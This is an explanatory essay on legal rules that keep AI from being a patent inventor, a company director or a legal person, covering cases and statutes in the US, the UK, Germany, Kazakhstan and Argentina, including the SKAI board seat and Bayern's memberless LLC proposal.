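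Fortress accepted during the lawsuit that Lin and Huang were also inventors. It added Lin as an inventor but could not find Huang. A court can correct a patent's list of inventors only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), the judges held that this requirement covered Huang, so the court could not add him. They concluded that leaving out an inventor invalidates a patent if the error cannot be corrected, so both patents were invalid.

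Lawyers quickly saw the case's relevance to AI. In an alert republished by Mondaq, Crowell & Moring points out that Fortress could have fixed its patents if Huang had been found, whereas no one can ever add an AI as an inventor. In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, Fortress Iron told the court that it had since found Huang and had asked the patent office to add his name.

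The ruling most threatens a patent in which an AI conceived every claim. The named person is not the inventor, and no one else can be named instead, so the error cannot be corrected. It is less clear that one AI-conceived claim would invalidate the others. *Fortress Iron* concerned a missing human inventor, and a patent with one AI-conceived claim may already list every human who invented anything in it. A court could cancel that claim and leave the others in force.

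The withdrawn 2024 guidance supports the warning more directly. Under it, inventorship was improper in any patent with a claim to which no human contributed significantly, even if humans invented the other claims. But for applications still under examination, the remedy was to cancel or amend the claim. The warning is therefore a reasonable precaution for companies, but the Federal Circuit has not adopted it.

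If a human and an AI both contributed to a patent claim, its validity depends on how courts see the AI. If they see it as a tool, the patent doesn't need to list it as an inventor. The law firm Volpe Koenig argues that persuading a court to treat the AI as a rightful joint inventor would make the patent invalid, because the law requires a patent to list all its inventors but forbids listing an AI. The patent office avoids that result by comparing AI to laboratory equipment, but this comparison does not bind courts. In mid-November 2026, 商傳媒 reported that judges had not yet ruled on the office's approach.

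### Other patent offices

The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor, so Kim warns that a company with an AI-designed drug has the same problem outside the United States. Singh, Sareen and Joshi's *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* describes a similar position in India, where people who contribute to an AI-assisted invention can still claim patent rights.

Countries differ more on how much the human must do. The Swiss court accepted Thaler as an inventor, but under the 2024 US guidance it would probably have had to refuse him. Under that guidance, recognising DABUS's output would not have been enough, and training DABUS would have counted only if he had aimed the training at a specific problem, which he said he had not. The German ruling in his favour also seems to require less of the human than the US test of conception does.

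### Whether the requirement has held

The United States still bans naming an AI as inventor, and better models have not weakened the ban. The patent office applies it to AI systems "regardless of their sophistication". The law also still requires a human to conceive the invention, and the 2025 guidance restates this. But the office barely checks whether a human did, so the requirement's effect depends on lawsuits and the fear of them.

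It is hard to measure how often people already patent inventions that an AI conceived, because applicants do not have to report using AI as such. Other evidence is indirect. The patent office described AI as "ubiquitous" in 2024, and PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes AI agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design and materials research. Crowell & Moring suggests that companies audit the patents they already own for AI involvement. Nixon Peabody tells companies to start asking their inventors about it, which suggests that some do not ask now. But law firms have an interest in selling such reviews, and none of this evidence shows that a particular patent lacks a human inventor.

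The requirement still matters for valuable patents, such as those on drugs, where a competitor has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. But the lawsuit may come late. In Kim's hypothetical, the manufacturer attacks the patent years after the drug's approval, when the company's other protection from competition is about to run out. If nobody thinks an AI-conceived invention is worth a lawsuit, its patent can stay in force until it expires.

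## AI as a company director

Company law, like patent law, requires a human to be named on a form. But an inventor's role ends once the invention exists, while directors must keep making decisions for as long as they hold office. A director who leaves those decisions to an AI may be breaking the law even though the form is accurate.

The board of directors runs a company or supervises the managers who do. It appoints the chief executive, approves large transactions and decides whether to issue shares. Directors are fiduciaries, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes as people entrusted with power for someone else's benefit. They owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and taking reasonable trouble over decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. British law adds a duty to exercise independent judgment, and courts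 elsewhere mostly reach a similar result through the duties of care and loyalty.

### Rules that directors must be human

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". California and Nevada also require human directors, according to Cal Corporate Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada requires them to be at least 18.

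The British rule is weaker. The Companies Act 2006 requires "at least one director who is a natural person", so the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to bar most corporate directors, but ministers had not brought the change into force ten years later. An AI is not a legal person, so it could not be one of the other directors itself, but a company whose decisions an AI makes could be.

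Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only natural persons with full legal capacity to sit on the management board, the body that runs a German public company from day to day. This excludes software, as well as companies and children. The Act also requires the management board to run the company on its own responsibility. German lawyers take this to mean that the board cannot delegate the core of its job.

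Lawmakers wrote these rules with companies in mind, and the rules exclude AI as a side effect, much as the American inventor rule does. Their main purpose is accountability. Courts can order human directors to pay compensation or ban them from running companies, which gives directors a reason to be careful. Neither penalty works on software, which owns nothing and has no career to lose. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, makes the related point that nobody can vouch that a bot is "fit and proper" to be a director.

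Some American legal scholars want to relax the rule. Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that many of the reasons for it are historical and that companies should be free to have AI directors alongside human ones. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, praises an article by Zhaoyi Li that suggests an AI agent could serve effectively in a human-like decision-making role. Freedom of contract is a good argument when applied to shareholders, since they can choose what to invest in. It is weaker for employees and people the company injures, who never agreed to the arrangement. More capable AI would not solve their problem, although compulsory insurance might.

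### AI systems given a place on a board

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm interested in treatments for age-related disease, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, and the firm said the algorithm would have an equal vote on investments. It was never legally a director, because Hong Kong had no procedure for appointing software, and the firm treated it as an observer. The human directors agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL approved, which gave the algorithm a veto only as long as they kept to the agreement.

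Other companies have used AI in the boardroom without claiming that it votes. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) describes Aiden Insight, a system that the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC made a board observer. It follows discussions live and offers data and proposals. The law on who can be a director does not cover observers, so IHC did not need an exception. According to a newspaper report that Birchall cites, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, in April 2026. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but said this was "very uncommon".

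The best-documented AI director is SKAI, which Kazakhstan's government elected to the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, on 26 September 2025. The government is the fund's only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. It runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting.

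Kazakh law appears to forbid this. The general statute, *On joint stock companies*, provides that "An individual only may be a member of the board of directors." When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a special law about itself, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that the special law determines who chooses the directors, but not who is eligible, and that the general statute applies wherever the special law does not provide otherwise. On the fund's reading, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board, which Kazakh company law does not allow.

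Ospanov's reading is more convincing, and Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator also says the appointment breaches national law. SKAI has stayed on the board as a pilot.

The fund's documents describe SKAI's position in different ways. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report for 2025, counts SKAI among the board's eight members and not among its four independent directors. The fund's annual report lists AI processing information and preparing recommendations "to support decision-making" among the board's improvements that year, which sounds more like an adviser's role than a director's.

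SKAI's voting also raises a practical problem. Kazakh directors may not pass their functions to anyone else, and Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing without meeting. This has almost certainly come up already. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election, but the board met in person only five times in all of 2025. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been a written vote, and a person probably had to submit its ballot.

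Under the general statute, a director can challenge an irregular decision in court if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision. A shareholder can do so if the decision violates the shareholder's or the company's rights. This fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI and also chooses the other directors. Outside investors have no such right, so Ospanov advises those who do business with the group to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision. The statute still bans AI directors, but the authorities have so far let SKAI serve openly on the board, where it has one of eight votes.

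### How far human directors can rely on AI

An AI can run a company without a seat on its board. If the human directors approve whatever it recommends, they nominally comply with the rule that directors must be natural persons, but the AI makes the decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's plans to use AI in ordinary business decisions could matter more than SKAI's single vote. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, the fund is extending its AI assistants to the companies it owns and wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years.

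Using AI to support human directors is usually legal. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, employees' reports, or an outside expert chosen with reasonable care by the company. But the expert has to be a "person", so a director who relies directly on a chatbot may not be protected. It would be safer for a qualified employee to check the output and present it to the board as their own report. A Delaware board can delegate almost all of its authority to committees, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains, but these consist of directors, so their members are human too.

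The collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 strongly influenced English law on delegation. One trader, Nick Leeson, had run up enormous losses that his superiors did not understand or check. In a later case about whether to ban some of those superiors from running companies, the court held that directors may delegate tasks and reasonably trust the people who do them, but must keep supervising and understand the business well enough to do so. A board that let an AI trade without anyone understanding how it made money would be in much the same position as Leeson's superiors.

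Companies can loosen some of these duties in advance. The British duty of independent judgment allows directors to act as the company's constitution authorises, so a constitution could perhaps tell them to follow an algorithm. They would still owe a duty of care, and following an obviously malfunctioning system would breach it. Delaware lets a company's certificate of incorporation give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", which excludes an AI but does not obviously rule out a human who always follows an AI's instructions.

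Suppose the board of a hotel chain asks an AI which hotels to buy. If the directors study its analysis, question the assumptions and then agree, they are relying on advice, even if they agree every time. If they pass a resolution to buy whatever the AI recommends, they have abdicated, because they have given up the decision before knowing what it is. Directors who look at each recommendation for a minute and always approve are in between. They could have refused, but only by studying and questioning the analysis, which they had stopped doing.

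The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies, sued former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over their handling of risks including money laundering. The non-executive directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when important papers arrived minutes before it started. Justice Michael Lee criticised this argument. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* explains that he relied on an earlier ruling that a board can and must control the information it receives.

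Lee accepted that directors now commonly use AI to get through their papers, but he worried about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without any agreed policy (quoted in Neely, *AI in the boardroom*, 2026). He also said that technology can help directors understand but "cannot displace judgment" (quoted in AAP, *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*). These remarks did not decide the case, in which the court found that the former chief executive and the former general counsel had breached their duties but the non-executive directors had not (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026).

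AI played a bigger part in another Australian case from 2026, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*. Two directors who were also shareholders wanted to remove a third, and asked ChatGPT how to do it instead of taking legal advice. Neely reports that ChatGPT's answer treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution. The court found that the two had acted oppressively and said ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". They lost because of how they treated a fellow shareholder, and the ruling does not make it unlawful to ask an AI for advice.

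*AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports a similar warning in South Africa that directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess an honest and informed decision that turns out badly.

Directors may also be faulted for using too little AI. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that shareholders and others may expect boards to be more diligent once AI lets them analyse more information. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but the argument is plausible. If a cheap tool would have spotted a fraud in the accounts, a court might one day ask why nobody ran it. As the tools improve, the duty of care will push directors to follow their output, while the duty of independent judgment will still require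 directors to decide for themselves.

### Who would sue

Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company is normally the one that sues. A board is unlikely to sue itself, so in practice the claim comes from a new board after a takeover, a liquidator after a bankruptcy, or shareholders who get a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf. Some countries also let a regulator sue. In ASIC's case against Star, the court disqualified the two executives and ordered them to pay penalties, as ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports.

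Delaware makes this kind of lawsuit difficult because it allows companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large ones do. Shareholders then have to show something worse, such as bad faith, which can include making no attempt to oversee an important risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, one of the oversight cases that Blycha and colleagues cite, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice-cream company that had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. Directors who handed a vital part of the business to an AI and never asked about it could face a similar claim, but directors who read the AI's reports and agreed with them would be much harder to sue.

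Another possible defendant under British law is the "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. An AI cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person, but someone who controls the AI might be. If a majority shareholder sets a system's goals and the board always follows the system's recommendations, a court could treat the shareholder as giving the instructions through the software. A firm that only sells the same software to many boards would be much less likely to be held liable, since it is not directing any particular company.

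Any of these claimants would need evidence that the directors had stopped deciding. Neely advises boards to keep minutes that let an outsider distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. But an AI can write convincing minutes, including doubts that a director supposedly raised. Shareholders also rarely sue over decisions that make money. If AI systems give better advice, boards that rubber-stamp it will cause fewer losses and face fewer lawsuits, so their nominal compliance will be harder to detect.

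### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has proposed a way for software to control a company with no human in charge even on paper. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members. An LLC does not need a board, so the rule that directors must be human does not apply. Bayern's method has four steps:

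1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits the LLC to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. The person transfers the algorithm, and any money or property it needs, to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company that has no members and must still follow its operating agreement.

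The LLC is a legal person, so by controlling it the algorithm can in effect own property, make contracts and sue, without becoming a legal person itself.

The obvious objection is that, under the model statute that many states have adopted in some version, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this rule is only a default, because the statute lists the provisions that an operating agreement cannot change and the 90-day rule is not clearly among them. As a fallback, he suggests setting up two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that neither is ever without a member.

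Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that a court would accept any of this. The 90-day period exists to let the heirs of a sole owner who dies keep the business going. A judge could reasonably conclude that legislators did not mean it to create companies that belong to nobody. Delaware's LLC statute is less helpful to Bayern than the model one, because it generally dissolves a company with no members unless someone joins. No court appears to have ruled on such a company, and these objections make it unwise for anyone with much money at stake to rely on the fourth step.

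Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thinks the legal gap is real and that states will not close it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki argues that states compete for the fees they earn from registering companies, so a state that questions founders closely about who will control a company loses business to one that does not. American courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to a company's internal affairs, wherever it operates, so one permissive state would be enough to keep the gap open. LoPucki expects criminals to be among those most eager to use it, since there would be no human controller to arrest.

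The record since then is mixed. Congress passed a law that would have made most small companies report their real owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A bill in Argentina for companies run by AI looks like the competition LoPucki predicted. But Delaware, which has won more of this competition than any other state, still requires human directors, and some American states have moved to deny AI personhood and office.

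Someone who wants software to run a business can also skip Bayern's fourth step. If the founder stays on as the only member and never overrules the algorithm, the company works in almost the same way, and nobody can argue that it has dissolved. The main drawback for the founder is having to remain a member. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement remove the fiduciary duties that a director would owe, but not the duty to deal in good faith.

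## American state laws that deny AI personhood and office

Four American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. None of these laws mentions directors, managers or officials. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would go further by barring AI from running companies.

### The four laws

AI was a side issue in Idaho's personhood law. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts that the farming industry brought the subject to the bill's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, because it worried about legal rights for animals. When a colleague asked whether the issue was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols said it was not, but that the bill was "proactive". Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably included humans and companies, and she replaced it within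 a week. The final version, in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars the state's courts, legislative bodies and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, such as a company, so it rules out a limited, company-like status for AI as well as a human-like one. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, sued in January 2025 to have the law struck down as unconstitutional. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May because it was not a dispute the court could hear.

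North Dakota's legislators started with an outright ban that listed corporations as non-persons, but ended with a definition of "person". *House Bill No. 1361* defines the term to include individuals, organisations and government bodies but exclude AI, animals and inanimate objects.

Tennessee's legislature also narrowed its bill before passing it. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original bill defined "life", "natural person" and "human being" too, and counted embryos as human beings from fertilisation. An amendment removed these provisions and left only the rule that "person" in Tennessee's statutes does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

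The Tennessee sponsors pointed to companies with AI "CEOs" and to chatbots on election ballots (Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026)). The new definition does not by itself stop either, because it matters only where another Tennessee statute requires a "person". A company that calls its software a chief executive may not be relying on any such statute.

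### Bills that have not become law

Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state with such a law. Its House passed HB 3546, which resembles Idaho's law, by 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill reached the Senate calendar in April, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead from 14 May.

In Missouri, a House committee combined two bills into an "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act". A committee voted 9 to 0 in favour of it on 30 March 2026, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The Senate's version, SB 1012, was before a House committee on 12 May, a few days before the deadline for passing bills, and it is unclear whether it went further.

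Representative Thad Claggett introduced Ohio's HB 469 in September 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. The bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of the two-year session.

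In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reports on the newest proposal, in which Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, which suggests that support is widening. By Liebman's count, Republicans in Idaho and Utah voted 162 to 5 for the bills there and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against, though the arguments in those states were mostly about animals and nature.

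Some states are still mainly concerned with legal rights for nature. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's June 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review, reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of 11 categories denied legal personhood. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights.

### What Ohio's bill would change

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and denies them every form of legal personhood. This would have little immediate effect, because the law already treats software as property and few, if any, Ohio rules appear to depend on whether a program can feel anything. The declaration would matter if a court later wanted to protect an AI for its own sake. Another clause voids marriages to AI systems, though Ohio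 does not recognise such marriages now.

Under the clause on office, AI systems may not be "designated, appointed, or serve as" an officer, director, manager or anything similar in a company or partnership, and any such appointment is void. Many states already require directors to be natural persons, so the clause matters more for officers, such as chief executives, and for managers of LLCs, which can often be companies rather than people. The bill sets no penalty for appointing an AI and does not settle what happens to contracts that an AI manager has already made. A customer who dealt with the AI in good faith could probably still enforce them, because the company had presented it as having authority.

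Suppose a human manager at a property company lets an AI choose every tenant and set every rent, and has never overruled it. The company has appointed a human, so there is no appointment to void. A court might find that the AI "serves" as a manager, since the bill uses that word as well as "appointed". But the clause sets no consequence for serving without an appointment, so the human manager would keep the job and the leases would stand.

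Another clause might affect this manager indirectly. It requires owners of an AI system to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" if the system's output could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. If the AI unlawfully rejected tenants, their lawyers could use the manager's record of approving all its decisions as evidence against the company.

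Under the bill, an AI cannot own property, which is already the law. The bill adds that whatever an AI generates or manages belongs to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Those are often three different companies. If a games studio uses a rented model to write software, the model's developer could use this wording to argue that it owns the software. The clause also does not affect a company that owns property and does whatever an algorithm decides, as in Bayern's proposal, because the company is the legal owner.

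The biggest change is to liability. Under the bill, "any direct or indirect harm" from an AI system is the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed it, even if someone misused it. Read literally, this makes them liable without fault, which is harsher than ordinary negligence law and would make the separate clause on negligent oversight mostly unnecessary. The bill also doesn't specify whether the owner or the user is liable. Its definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" a system, so a developer is also an owner. But another clause protects developers from liability for other people's misuse unless there was negligence or a design defect.

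Judges would have to resolve this. The drafting is careless in smaller ways too. Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research service, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

Ohio's bill also covers companies that set up a subsidiary to avoid liability. An injured person could hold the parent company liable by showing, for example, that it deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages. The bill words this as an exception to a general rule that parent companies are not liable. Missouri's *HB 1769*, whose text is otherwise almost the same, just lets courts hold parent companies accountable in such cases.

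### Three drafting techniques

These laws and bills use three techniques: redefining "person", listing forbidden roles, and assigning liability. None sets a numerical threshold that better models could make obsolete, but the definition of AI can also go out of date. Missouri's combined House bill borrows a definition from federal law that describes systems working towards "human-defined objectives", so a lawyer could argue that it excludes an AI that sets its own goals. Ohio's definition avoids this problem by covering any system that can simulate humanlike thinking, including "artificial superintelligence".

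North Dakota and Tennessee redefined "person", and the bans on granting personhood in Idaho and Utah work in much the same way. These laws create no position that a human could hold on paper, so nominal compliance is not an issue. They are easy to avoid, because none of the four stops software from acting through a company. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. The conflict may be smaller than Halsey thinks, since the company is the legal person and the software is only its tool. The formal rule could also change without much notice, because a later statute can define "person" differently for its own purposes.

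A list of forbidden roles is easier to understand, and some states already use one to keep AI from working as a therapist. But it is the technique that is easiest to comply with in name only, as with the property manager. A company can also avoid the list by registering in a state without one. If AI managers became common in other states, businesses would probably press for exceptions, and a legislature could grant them one role at a time.

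Assigning liability handles nominal compliance best, because the company pays whether a human or an AI made the decision. People can still avoid liability by putting the AI in a company with few assets, so the clauses on parent companies matter. Its weak point is politics. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), the internet industry group NetChoice told legislators that the bill would create "an untenable regulatory and liability regime". TechNet, another industry group, testified against Ohio's bill. According to a summary by the Missouri House of Representatives, the committee that combined the House bills removed "manufacturer" and "owner" from the list of responsible parties and defined "deployer" and "end-user".

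The four laws that passed leave out liability. The provisions states have enacted so far cost companies almost nothing, while liability rules, which are the most likely to keep working as AI improves, appear only in bills that have not passed.

### The case for acting early

Supporters mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that he wanted to settle the matter early so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Another supporter, the Idaho Freedom Foundation, backed Idaho's law partly because it sees owning and controlling technology as a fundamental right.

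Companies cannot now shift blame in this way. Liebman found no court or government that has recognised an AI as a person, except perhaps Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, probably as a publicity stunt. The laws therefore protect against a future change. They are still useful because a company that wanted its AI to carry its own liability would have to persuade a legislature to reverse itself in public. Without them, it might have needed to persuade only one sympathetic judge.

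Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, shares the supporters' worry, but he told SAN that the confusion over whether a chatbot is a product or a service is more pressing, because the liability rules are very different. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would settle that by classifying chatbots as consumer products. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) explains that providers could then be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. This would do more for an injured user than any of the four personhood laws, although the bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

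Supporters also want the law to be clear before anyone needs it. Mark Pody, the Tennessee Senate sponsor, wanted to draw the line "while AI is still in its infancy". It is probably easier to refuse AI legal rights before businesses depend on them, but legislators are then deciding about systems that do not exist yet. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that treating every future system as an object could make the law incoherent, for example if people want to leave an inheritance to a robot companion. They would consider personhood only for some advanced systems, but the state laws make no such distinction.

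### Laws with no review date

Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no way to respond to new evidence. None has a sunset clause, which would make it expire unless legislators renewed it, and none provides for a scientific review. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. He would let states deny personhood today, but with a ten-year expiry date or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed.

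A legislature can amend its laws whenever it likes. This is true even in Utah, where the law forbids the legislature to grant AI personhood, because one legislature cannot bind the next. Legislators can change their minds quickly, as Nichols did in Idaho, but she was fixing a bill still under debate. Once a law is in force, someone has to put the subject back on the agenda, and an AI cannot vote or sue. The companies that make AI could lobby for a change, but legislators would have good reason to suspect their motives.

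Rost also fears that officials will treat the scientific question as closed. He compares the laws to a 1996 ban on using federal public-health money to promote gun control, after which funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent, although the research remained legal. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes, because the AI laws do not regulate research funding.

His objection is stronger against the bills in Ohio and Missouri than against the laws already in force. The laws in force deny AI a legal status, which a legislature can reasonably do whatever the science shows. Ohio's bill also declares that AI cannot feel, which none of those laws does. When someone asked the bill's sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his own image. The bill does not need this declaration to hold companies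 responsible. Dog owners are already liable for much of the harm their dogs do, even though few people doubt that dogs are sentient.

Reviewing the four existing laws every ten years would carry little risk. If a legislature forgot to renew one and it expired, AI still would not become a person, because no other law makes it one.

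## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

On 29 May 2026, Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. Most of it concerns ordinary companies, but a few provisions would let AI run a company's business and make management decisions. The bill is the clearest attempt so far to remove a role-based ban by statute. By contrast, Kazakhstan's government put an AI on a board even though the law there appears to forbid it.

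Milei wants Argentina to be the first country to let AI run a company, according to *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026). Current law does not allow this. El Cronista explains that a company's members must be human beings, or legal persons with human representatives, and that every type of company but one needs at least two members.

### The automated company and the DAO

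The bill's new company forms include the automated company. Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, quotes its definition as a company that needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. It would work through algorithms or AI agents. A law firm's summary, Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, adds that the company's name must include the word "Automated".

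This definition is less radical than it sounds, because many companies that only hold shares in other companies already have no employees, though they do have human directors. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the original bill would also let companies use AI systems to make management decisions. That provision matters more for the ban on AI directors than the definition does.

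The other new form is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group whose rules run as code on a blockchain (a shared record maintained by many computers). In the Argentine version, members hold digital tokens instead of ordinary shares, and a program called the protocol runs the company. Some protocols let token holders vote, while others make every decision automatically and may be unable to handle situations their programmers did not foresee. The bill dissolves the company if its protocol can never run again.

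Under either form, the company, not the AI, would hold the assets and be the party to any contract, so Pessarini's description of the bill as granting legal personality to AI is imprecise. In practice the difference can be small, as in Bayern's proposal for a company without members.

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes human shareholders as optional. This is hard to reconcile with the rules for DAOs. A DAO's founding document must explain how the protocol ensures that only members who have passed identity checks can acquire or transfer tokens, and an AI agent has no identity document. But a company could presumably pass the checks, and the bill lets one single-member company own another, so there could be several companies between the DAO and any human owner.

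### The humans the bill keeps

Stanciuc points out that even the DAO, the most autonomous form in the bill, needs humans. A legal representative has to sign anything that requires a person's signature, and a promoter, who sets the company up, is liable without limit for its obligations at formation. Article 260 also requires the DAO's administrators to be human and the company to register their appointment and departure.

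The drafters probably had practical reasons for this that have nothing to do with checking the AI's decisions. Until a new company is on the register, creditors need someone else to answer for its debts. Other laws also assume that a person will sign certain documents, and a new company law would not change that by itself. A DAO that has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency must also make one of its representatives the compliance officer. The agency's head, Matías Álvarez, assured senators that the bill keeps the country in line with international standards, according to the Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* (2026).

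The promoter's unlimited liability is also brief, ending when the company is registered and takes over the early debts. If a DAO's trading program loses its customers' savings in the company's second year, the customers can claim against the company's assets, which under the bill cover damage that the protocol causes, but not against the promoter.

The administrators stay in their posts, but they are liable only if they cause harm deliberately, abuse their powers, or break the law, the bylaws or the instructions of the company's competent body. An administrator who leaves everything to the protocol might do none of these things. Overriding the protocol could be riskier if a court treated the protocol's decisions as the company's instructions. Under the bill's original terms, the administrators would give courts and officials someone to contact, but they would have little reason to supervise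 the AI.

### The debate in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. He and two other officials spoke for more than an hour before taking questions. The meeting ended without a committee report, according to Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026). The debate was due to continue the following week, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026), but the second hearing did not take place until 11 August. Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) described the government's senators as reviving the stalled bill.

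Many of the objections in August had nothing to do with AI. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that officials who run company registries in two provinces accused the government of encroaching on provincial powers. The senate of a third province, Corrientes, made a similar complaint in its *Resolución Nº 14*, which lists six articles of the bill. Some supporters also had other aims, such as better ways to settle disputes between shareholders. Because the AI provisions are part of a complete new company law, they could pass or fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

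The government made a concession on AI when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that the bill would be stricter about who is responsible for an automated company. El Día reported on 20 August that each such company would need a natural or legal person accountable for how it operates, and concluded that this rules out a company with no human involvement.

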